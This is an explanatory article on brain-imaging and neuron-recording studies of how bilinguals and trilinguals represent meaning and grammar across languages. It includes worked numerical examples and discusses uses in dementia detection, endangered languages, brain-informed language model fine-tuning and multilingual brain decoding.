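Here β is the list of weights and ‖β‖ is its length. Suppose a voxel has one weight for number-related words and one for action-related words. If its weights are (3, 4) in English and (8, 6) in Chinese, the lengths are 5 and 10. The scaled weights are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the shift is (−0.2, 0.2). The voxel is tuned more towards action-related words in English and more towards number-related words in Chinese.

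Such a shift barely affects transfer. The two sets of weights have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so if the two features vary independently and by the same amount, predictions from the English weights correlate at 0.96 with those from the Chinese weights. A study like MIT's, which measures only whether prediction carries over between languages, could therefore easily miss such differences.

In the real data, the main shift from one language to the other was between words about numbers and collections, such as "three" and "both", and words about actions and relationships, such as "leave" and "boyfriend". Voxels that responded to family, communication or thinking shifted towards actions and relationships in English and towards numbers and collections in Chinese. Voxels that responded to places, or to numbers and names, shifted in the opposite direction.

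Noise alone would make the weights differ a little between languages, so Chen looked for shifts in five participants that also explained the differences in the sixth. The team analysed two participants' data only after settling on its methods, and it got similar results with embeddings from mBERT. The shifts are probably real, at least in these six people.

The shifts may not come from the languages themselves, because Chinese was every participant's first language and English their second. They also mostly spoke Chinese with their families and English at school or work. Testing native English speakers who learned Chinese later could show whether the shifts depend on the language or on when and where people use it. The embeddings also predicted responses to Chinese better than to English, although the English recordings weren't noisier. Chen suggests that other processes, such as mental control,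 may make up more of the response to English.

### Single neurons in four patients

A team from Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University recorded individual neurons, a much finer scale than a voxel, and published the results in the journal *Cell* in 2026. The four participants had severe epilepsy, and doctors had placed electrodes in their brains as part of their treatment. According to the lead author's account of the study, *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026), all four had learned English and Spanish by about age five and used both every day.

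The electrodes were in the hippocampus, a deep brain structure that is important for memory and lies outside the core language network. *Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task* describes an earlier experiment in which Spanish–English bilinguals saw a mixed list of words from both languages and judged which ones they had seen before. The *Cell* study used continuous speech instead. *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that all four patients listened to stories and podcasts for about two hours. Two of them also read 99 short phrases aloud in each language and held unscripted conversations lasting 32 to 99 minutes.

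The researchers found that usually only a handful of neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and *amigos*. Most responded to one set of meanings in English and a largely unrelated set in Spanish.

The relations between words were much more alike. For each word, the team treated the activity of all the recorded neurons as one point in space, then measured the distances between the points. If two words were close together in English, their translations tended to be close in Spanish. The researchers call this a shared semantic geometry. It remained when they left out neurons that responded alike in both languages, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*.

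### How can every neuron change while the distances stay the same?

A rotation does this. In the following example, two neurons respond to four words. Each number is a neuron's activity relative to its own average, so a negative number means the neuron fires less than usual.

| Word | Neurons A and B in English | Neurons A and B in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| dog / *perro* | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| cat / *gato* | (3, −1) | (1, 3) |
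| hammer / *martillo* | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| saw / *sierra* | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) |

The Spanish points are the English points after a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x). All eight numbers are different, but the distances are the same. The distance between two points is

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

The distance between "dog" and "cat" is √(0² + 2²) = 2 in English and √(2² + 0²) = 2 in Spanish. Between "dog" and "hammer", it is 6 in both languages. Animals are close to each other and far from tools whichever language the person hears.

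But the neurons switch roles between languages. Neuron A distinguishes animals from tools in English, while neuron B does so in Spanish. Yan says the two languages have different "readout axes", meaning another brain area would have to combine the neurons' activity differently for each language to get the same information. Yan suggests this helps keep the languages from interfering with each other.

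Now suppose a researcher fits an encoding model to neuron A's responses in English, using a language model that gives each word and its translation the same embedding. For the four Spanish words, the encoding model will predict 3, 3, −3 and −3. The actual responses are −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the correlation is

(3 × −1 + 3 × 1 + −3 × −1 + −3 × 1) / √(36 × 4) = 0

Prediction for neuron B fails in the same way. The encoding model learned the English responses perfectly, and the relations between the words are identical in Spanish, but the model's weights don't predict the Spanish responses unless the rotation is applied.

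A researcher who knows the rotation can predict the Spanish responses from the English ones. The words for dog, cat and hammer are enough to work out the quarter turn, and applying it to the English response to "saw" gives (1, −3), the correct response to *sierra*. The *Cell* team did something similar with the real recordings. Dolan reports that the team rotated the English responses to predict responses to a Spanish word it had left out.

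This makes the phrase "common code" ambiguous. Two languages can share a geometry but use different codes for the same information, with a fixed rule linking the codes. The MIT test could miss such a link because it applies the same weights to a new language without any rotation.

According to *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the preprint of the *Cell* study, the language model mBERT also has a shared geometry with different readout axes for the two languages. Zada and colleagues found that weights fitted on English embeddings carried over to French and Chinese, which should not happen if the axes differed a lot in every respect. The directions that matter for predicting brain scans must therefore be fairly well aligned. Yan notes that mBERT is more sensitive to spelling, such as the letters that "universe" and *universo* have in common, while the neurons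 seem to follow meaning more closely.

Four patients is a very small sample, and one of them was under general anaesthesia after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe. Dolan writes that this patient's data largely matched the others'. The languages are also related and have many similar words. Yan, quoted by Baylor College of Medicine, asks whether the geometry would look the same for English and Mandarin, and whether people are born with it or develop it as they learn a second language. Researchers can't answer either question from these recordings, because all the patients had known both languages since early childhood.

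### Grammar can be shared too

The MIT team attributes the shared part of the brain's response to meaning. In *A Shared Neural Mechanism for Abstract Grammatical Computations across Languages in Bilinguals*, Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta (2026) found evidence that the brain also handles some grammar the same way in two languages. (This Chen is Xuanyi Jessica Chen of New York University, not Catherine Chen.) They tested 23 highly proficient Spanish–English bilinguals with MEG, which tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond.

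Participants saw a noun, such as "boat", and then heard the start of a phrase. They had to say "boats" after "two" and "boat" after "one". After "say", they repeated whatever was on the screen. The Spanish version used *dos*, *un* and *di*. Each person did 672 trials per language.

The design separates changing a word's grammar from changing its sound. A participant who sees "boats" and hears "two" has to choose the plural but says the same word on the screen. "Tuna" sounds the same in the singular and the plural. The researchers also included invented words, which have no meaning to look up.

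The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish trials that required a singular or plural form from those that required only repetition. A classifier trained on English also worked on Spanish, and vice versa. It generalised from plurals with an added ending to plurals without one, like "tuna", and from real words to invented ones. Transfer between the languages was no better for words that look alike in English and Spanish than for other words. These results suggest that the classifier did not depend on the sound or meaning of particular nouns.

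The classifiers worked best across languages when they allowed for a time difference of about 110 milliseconds, because the relevant activity came earlier in Spanish. Participants also answered faster in Spanish, averaging 886 milliseconds compared with 957 in English. The researchers connect the two findings, but participants with a larger difference in response speed did not have a larger difference in brain timing.

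To compare locations, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which divides the area that is active in both languages by the area that is active in at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

On an index where 1 means complete overlap, the frontal lobe scored 0.94 and the temporal lobe 0.91. But MEG blurs neighbouring sources together, so two slightly different areas could also produce a high score. The classifiers' success is better evidence.

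The cues could also explain the result. Every trial that required a grammatical choice began with a number word, "one" or "two", and every repetition trial began with "say", so a classifier could have picked up the difference between hearing a number and hearing an instruction to speak. That difference is also the same in English and Spanish, and it would be present with "tuna" and with invented words. Some of the brain differences began within 50 milliseconds of the start of the cue, which is probably too early for a listener to have recognised the word, let alone chosen a plural. The experiment would be more convincing if the repetition cue also contained a number.

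English and Spanish also form these plurals in almost the same way, with *-s*, *-es* or no ending. The researchers chose them for that reason, and they say future work should test languages whose word endings differ much more. Bozic, another researcher, expresses the same reservation in Smithsonian magazine's *How Does a Bilingual Speaker's Brain Process Two Languages?* There is some evidence from Korean and English, a less similar pair. Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta cite a 2025 study by Cho and Brennan that used scalp electrodes and found that a classifier for singular and plural could transfer between the two languages.

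The result doesn't contradict the MIT study, which tested whether transfer is better between languages with similar grammar and found no evidence that it is. The brain could process plurals the same way in all 21 languages, and then grammatical similarity would make no difference to transfer. The MIT scans were also far too slow to detect a process that lasts a few tenths of a second.

### One brain with three languages

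With trilingual people, researchers can test whether the first language has more in common with one of the other two. Thuy, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Assimilation and Accommodation in Trilinguals*, scanned 15 native Chinese speakers who were proficient in Japanese and English. They used a 7-tesla scanner with 1.6-millimetre voxels, somewhat smaller than in most of the other studies.

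Participants looked at drawings of common objects and named them silently in one of the three languages. They pressed a button to show whether each name began with the same letter as the one before, using the Latin alphabet for all three languages. Pictures avoid the visual differences between Chinese characters and English letters, which could affect brain responses before participants process meaning.

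All three languages activated much the same frontal, parietal and occipital areas. Japanese produced more activity than Chinese in two areas at the back of the left hemisphere, while English and Chinese did not differ significantly. The researchers also correlated the activity patterns for each pair of languages within small spheres of tissue. The patterns for Chinese and English were more alike than those for Chinese and Japanese in parts of the right prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the cingulate gyrus.

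This is surprising because Japanese uses many Chinese characters. Thuy and colleagues suggest that the characters make Japanese harder for Chinese speakers, since a character usually has one pronunciation in Chinese but often has several in Japanese, depending on the word. They conclude that the structure of a second language affects how the brain accommodates it alongside the first.

The participants' histories offer a simpler explanation. They had started English at an average age of 6.6 and Japanese at 17.7. They were also slower in Japanese and answered correctly 77 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent in English and 93 percent in Chinese. The accuracy difference between Japanese and English fell just short of significance.

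Thuy and colleagues adjusted for age of learning and proficiency, but this can't fully solve the problem. The adjustment relies on differences between participants, for example someone who began Japanese at 14 and someone who began at 20. It can't show what would happen if Japanese came first, because no participant had learned it first. Four people also had no Japanese test scores, which left only 11 for the analyses of proficiency.

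In eight areas that the researchers had chosen in advance for their role in naming and control, no pair of languages was significantly more alike than another, so the only evidence for an effect of language structure comes from the search across the whole brain. The comparison also used one overall pattern for each language rather than one for each word. It therefore tests whether two languages activate the same tissue at a fine scale, but not whether the brain represents "dog" the same way in Chinese and Japanese.

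### From neurons to the whole network

The *Cell* study found that most neurons change what they respond to when the language changes, yet in the MIT study's scans, a predictor fitted on some languages works on others without any change. Averaging could explain how both findings can be true.

In the rotation example, neither neuron's Spanish responses could be predicted from its English ones. The average of the two neurons behaves differently:

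| Word | Average in English | Average in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| dog / *perro* | 2 | 1 |
| cat / *gato* | 1 | 2 |
| hammer / *martillo* | −1 | −2 |
| saw / *sierra* | −2 | −1 |

These averages correlate at 0.8. Total activity is higher for animals than for tools in both languages, although a different neuron causes the difference in each. A voxel sums the activity of far more neurons than this, and the MIT team then averaged over voxels, areas and people.

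Averaging does not guarantee this result, because a quarter turn in the opposite direction also keeps all the distances the same but makes the averages correlate at −0.8. With many neurons and a random rotation, the correlation would usually be close to zero. Shared geometry alone therefore can't explain why transfer succeeds in brain scans. Content that raises an area's overall activity in one language must also tend to raise it in the other.

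Measurements between the two extremes fit this account. In Catherine Chen's data, most voxels kept their general preference and shifted only slightly. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* recorded from eight Spanish–English bilinguals with electrodes inside the skull, each of which picks up the activity of many neurons. Responses to speech sounds were significantly correlated between the languages at 64 of 67 electrodes. That study measured responses to sound rather than meaning, but it also found much more agreement between languages than the *Cell* team found in single neurons.

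The studies differ in brain region as well as scale. The neurons were in the hippocampus, while the MIT team studied the language areas of the cortex, and these regions may work differently. The task can also matter. *Neurocognitive mechanisms supporting the generalization of concepts across languages* identifies how deeply people process a word as a key factor in whether the brain's response to its meaning generalises from one language to another. Someone who follows a story probably processes meaning more deeply than someone who checks the first letter of a word.

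The *Cell* team could test the averaging explanation with its existing recordings. It could add up the activity of all the recorded neurons in each patient, fit a predictor to the total in English and apply it to Spanish. If this predictor transferred better than those for most single neurons, averaging would be a good explanation for the apparent conflict. If it did not, a difference between the hippocampus and the language network would be the more likely explanation, although a few hundred neurons are a small sample compared with even one voxel.

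## What could the finding be used for?

Veerakone writes in MIT's release that as researchers develop AI language tools to diagnose brain disorders, the study "can extend their benefit to speakers of more languages", and that it may one day help keep endangered languages from vanishing. The Italian press repeated both ideas. Pace (2026), in *Il cervello umano usa un codice universale per comprendere tutte le lingue*, adds that the predictions worked even for less documented languages such as Marathi and Lithuanian. Neither is endangered, since tens of millions of people speak Marathi, and Lithuanian is the official language of a country. Both uses are still proposals, because De Varda and colleagues studied no patients and no endangered languages.

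### Detecting dementia from speech

Many AI language tools for brain disorders analyse what people say and need no brain scan. Cassella's *Scientists Discover a Speech Trait That Can Foreshadow Cognitive Decline* (2026) reports that changes in speech are among the earliest detectable signs of cognitive decline and may appear years before other symptoms. One recent tool, a "speech clock", estimates a person's age from the way they talk. Lrytas' *Kai balsas išduoda tikrąjį amžių* (2026) reports that researchers tested it on nearly 3,000 Spanish-speaking adults. Those who sounded older than they were had more cognitive problems, dementia and signs of rapid biological ageing. They also tended to live in worse social and economic conditions, so the clock may partly measure things like schooling.

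Other tools look at word choice. CORDIS's *What language analysis can tell us about brain health* describes an EU project in which people with Alzheimer's disease tended to use common, general words, such as "flower" instead of "rose". People with Parkinson's disease preferred concrete words, such as "piano" over "symphony". The patterns were the same in Latin American and European Spanish, and the researchers plan to test them in more languages.

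Oxford University Press (2024) warns in a blog post that a linguistic sign of a disease in one language may be irrelevant in another. Spanish speakers often leave out subject pronouns, for example, so a pronoun count that is informative in English could mean little in Spanish. The software that labels nouns and verbs also needs checking in each language, which is the purpose of *Automated parts–of–speech tagging in 52 language varieties* (2026).

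Knowing how healthy speakers of each language score matters as much as knowing which signs to look for. Suppose healthy English speakers average 100 on a speech score, with a standard deviation of 15, and a clinic flags anyone below 75. If the scores follow a bell curve, the clinic flags about 5 percent of healthy English speakers. If healthy speakers of another language average 90, because of its grammar or because the software makes more mistakes, the same cut-off flags 16 percent of them.

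The MIT finding gives some reason to try signs based on meaning before signs based on grammar, since "flower" is less specific than "rose" in most languages while grammar varies more. But a speech tool would depend on the language model giving translations similar embeddings, and whether it does so doesn't depend on the brain. The MIT participants were also only listening, whereas these tools assess speaking. The study therefore adds rather little to this approach.

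### From a group average to one patient

Researchers could play a story to a patient in a scanner and compare the response with an encoding model's prediction for healthy speakers. A poor match might be a sign that the patient's language network is not working normally. But De Varda and colleagues tested their predictions on responses averaged over two or three people, so researchers would have to find out how reliable the comparison is for one person.

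At the smoothness assumed earlier, a 4.5-minute recording is worth 30 independent images, and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.19. Suppose healthy people score 0.2 on average and a disease lowers this to 0.1. Chance variation would hide the difference. To reduce the standard deviation to 0.05, half the difference, the recording would have to be worth about 400 independent images:

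1 / √(400 − 1) ≈ 0.05

That takes about an hour of listening, which is a long time for someone with dementia to lie still. Healthy people also differ from one another, so even an hour might not be enough.

A low score could have causes other than disease. The patient might be hard of hearing, or might have moved or stopped listening. The language model might also handle the patient's language badly. Guo and colleagues found that the match between models and brains varies with the models' training data, so a clinic that used a mostly English model with English norms might wrongly classify many healthy Chinese speakers as impaired.

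Norms from younger people might work for older patients. *Language skills stay strong in older adults* (Trafton, 2026) describes an MIT study in which the language network's activity during language tasks was nearly identical in older and younger adults. Researchers would still have to confirm that this holds for encoding scores.

Clinical trials would then have to show that the scan improves on existing tests. Suppose it detects 80 percent of people with dementia and wrongly flags 10 percent of those without it. Among 1,000 people, 50 of whom have dementia, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so fewer than a third of the people it flagged would have dementia.

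Aphasia, a loss of the ability to speak or understand language, is a different case. Quanta Magazine's *The polyglot neuroscientist resolving how the brain parses language* (2025) explains that damage to the language network can cause aphasia while leaving sophisticated thinking intact. Doctors can often recognise aphasia by talking to the patient, so a scan would probably be more useful for finding which brain areas still respond to meaning. That would require a score for each area instead of the MIT team's single average.

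If all this worked, transfer between languages would greatly reduce the scanning needed. Recording 20 healthy speakers for an hour in each of the world's 7,000 languages would take 140,000 hours of scanner time. With transfer, researchers could fit the encoding model on a few well-studied languages. They would then need far fewer recordings of healthy speakers in each new language, to check the predictions and set the norms.

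### Endangered languages

Half of all languages are endangered, according to Bloemink (2025), a journalist in residence at the University of Amsterdam. Researchers can't yet apply the MIT method to most of them, because it makes predictions from the embeddings of a multilingual model that already handles the language. BLOOM, one of the models that brain researchers use most, supports 46 languages, less than 1 percent of all languages.

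Endangered languages often have little presence in digital tools and resources (Newsroom America, *Dartmouth Researchers Explore How AI Can Help Preserve Endangered Languages*, 2026). Some have no established writing system, so researchers couldn't transcribe a story in the usual way. Several groups are trying to make AI cover more languages. In *AI for everyone in every language* (Manyika, 2026), Google describes an effort to build models that go beyond text translation. Massey University's *AI speaks English* presents research that aims to make AI work for all languages and help prevent language loss.

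A model can represent an endangered language well enough to predict brain activity only after someone has collected the texts or recordings that are most useful for preserving it. Brain scans would add no vocabulary or grammar. The shared component of the brain's response also doesn't depend on the language, so it leaves out most of what disappears when a language is lost, such as its sounds, word endings and words with no close translation.

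Communities also have concerns that better predictions would not address. The Sateré-Mawé in Brazil are digitising their language to save it. Bloemink asks whether they can do so without large technology companies, and who owns a language.

A more plausible, indirect link is that brain recordings might partly compensate for missing text, if they could improve a language model in languages that make up little of its training data.

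### Training language models on brain recordings

Researchers have tried this in English since at least 2019, when Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe adjusted the model BERT to predict brain recordings (*Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*). The adjusted model predicted activity in language areas better than the original did.

Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) extended the method to English–Chinese bilinguals in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models (continued their training on new data) using brain scans of participants reading stories in both languages. They report that the fine-tuned models did better than the originals on most tasks in several languages, including some that the participants did not speak fluently.

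An earlier version gives the details. Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025), in *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models*, reused the recordings from Catherine Chen's study of six bilinguals. They took two versions of BERT, one trained on English and one on Chinese. The model read 20 tokens of a story at a time, and an added layer turned its output into a prediction for every voxel. Training then changed all of the model's weights, with a loss that rewards predictions for resembling the correct scan more than other scans. In simplified form, the loss for one prediction is

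loss = −log [exp(s_correct / τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ / τ)]

Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the prediction and scan j, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With two scans and τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.13 if the prediction has a similarity of 0.5 with the correct scan and 0.3 with the other. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69.

The researchers then tested the models on 10 English and seven Chinese language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They counted ties as improvements. The table separates the ties and adds the average change in score, in points out of 100:

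| Model and brain data | Tasks | Better | Equal | Worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 9 | 0 | 1 | +0.56 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | English | 6 | 1 | 3 | about 0 |
| English | Chinese | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.34 |

The gains within a language were small, and on average there was no gain in the other language. The largest improvement was 2.4 points, on an English test, and the largest drop was 2.5 points.

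The full paper has better results. In their slides, Negi and colleagues report that the multilingual model improved on eight of nine English tasks and all seven Chinese ones after fine-tuning on brain data in the same language. After fine-tuning on data in the other language, it improved on all nine English tasks and all seven Chinese ones. For German, French and Spanish, performance improved in two out of three cases.

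These counts don't show how large the gains were. If fine-tuning had no effect and each task's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of nine tasks would improve about 2 percent of the time, but at least two of three would improve half the time. The evidence of improvement is therefore weak for languages that neither the participants nor the training data covered.

The researchers attribute the transfer to the bilingual brain, because fine-tuning on data from bilingual people worked better than fine-tuning on data from monolingual people on six of seven tasks. They cite the 2025 version of the MIT study as a possible explanation. However, the two sets of recordings came from different people, so differences in data quality could also have contributed to the result.

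None of the languages tested is short of text. For a small language, the alternative to brain scans is to collect more text. An hour in a scanner costs far more than an hour of recording and transcribing speech, and the transcript can also be used to make a dictionary or teach children.

### Decoding what people hear in several languages

Some researchers hope that decoding, or working out from brain activity what a person heard, will eventually help patients who can't speak. Researchers usually build a new decoder for each case. *HDND* (2026), for example, covers recordings in English, Dutch, Mandarin and Cantonese but trains a separate model for each of its nine experimental conditions.

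Guo, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings*, instead built one system, UniDecoder, for 159 people and four languages. It converts brain activity into the embeddings of a multilingual model, then generates text to match them. The median word error rate was close to 0.80. This measure is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the original

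UniDecoder makes about four errors for every five words, but this word error rate counts synonyms as errors. If the original is "the dog chased the cat", the paraphrase "a puppy followed the kitten" has an error rate of 0.80, while the unrelated sentence "the man sold the car" has a lower rate of 0.60. For this reason, the researchers also compared the embeddings of the original and decoded texts.

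They used this second score to test whether other people's data can help when a person has provided little of their own. They removed 60 percent of each person's training data and measured how much of the full-data score remained:

| Training data | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the person's own data | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus speakers of the other two languages | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
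| The same, plus speakers of the same language | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Data from other languages recovered 20 to 40 percent of the loss, about half as much as data from the same language did. This is probably the most direct estimate of what transfer could save. It suggests that recordings in other languages help but don't fully replace recordings in the person's own language.

A newer system called SemDecoder also works in languages missing from its training data. In *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained it on brain data from people hearing *The Little Prince* in one language and tested it on data from people hearing the book in another. Its output beat text generated without brain data in all six pairings of training and test language among English, Chinese and French. It did best with input from brain areas where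 the relations between sentences were most alike across languages, mainly in the association cortex, which combines information from many sources.

They also took a decoder trained on the Chinese listeners and tested it on 97 native French speakers, who had heard short passages from *Alice* in a different laboratory. The decoder ranked 12 passages by how well they matched each person's scans. It did better than an untrained network, whether the passages were in French or, for 79 of the listeners, in English. The people, book, language and scanner were all new, which makes this a good independent check on the MIT result.

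### Why this is not mind reading

A decoder can beat chance on average and still reveal very little about any one person. Suppose it identifies which of two passages people heard and is right 55 percent of the time for each listener, barely better than a coin toss. If 101 people hear the same passage and the decoder's errors are independent from one listener to the next, its most common answer will be right about 84 percent of the time. Averaging over many people therefore gives more information about the passage than about what any one of them was thinking.

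SemDecoder relies on another kind of averaging for listeners in a new language group. Normally, each person has their own set of weights that converts their brain activity into a common format, and fitting these weights requires recordings of that person listening to known stories. Guo, Hu and colleagues had no such weights for the new listeners, so they ran each listener's scans through the weights of every person in the training group and averaged the results.

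Much of the decoded text's fluency also comes from the language model, BLOOM. At each step, BLOOM generates the 96 most likely next tokens, and the brain data only help to choose among them. The output can therefore be readable even when the scan contributed little to it.

The participants in these studies were also listening to or reading stories the researchers had chosen, so the decoders had to recover the language of the stories, not private thoughts. The MIT study didn't attempt decoding, and its data would be poorly suited to it because they give only one number for the whole language network every 2 seconds, and many different sentences could produce the same number.
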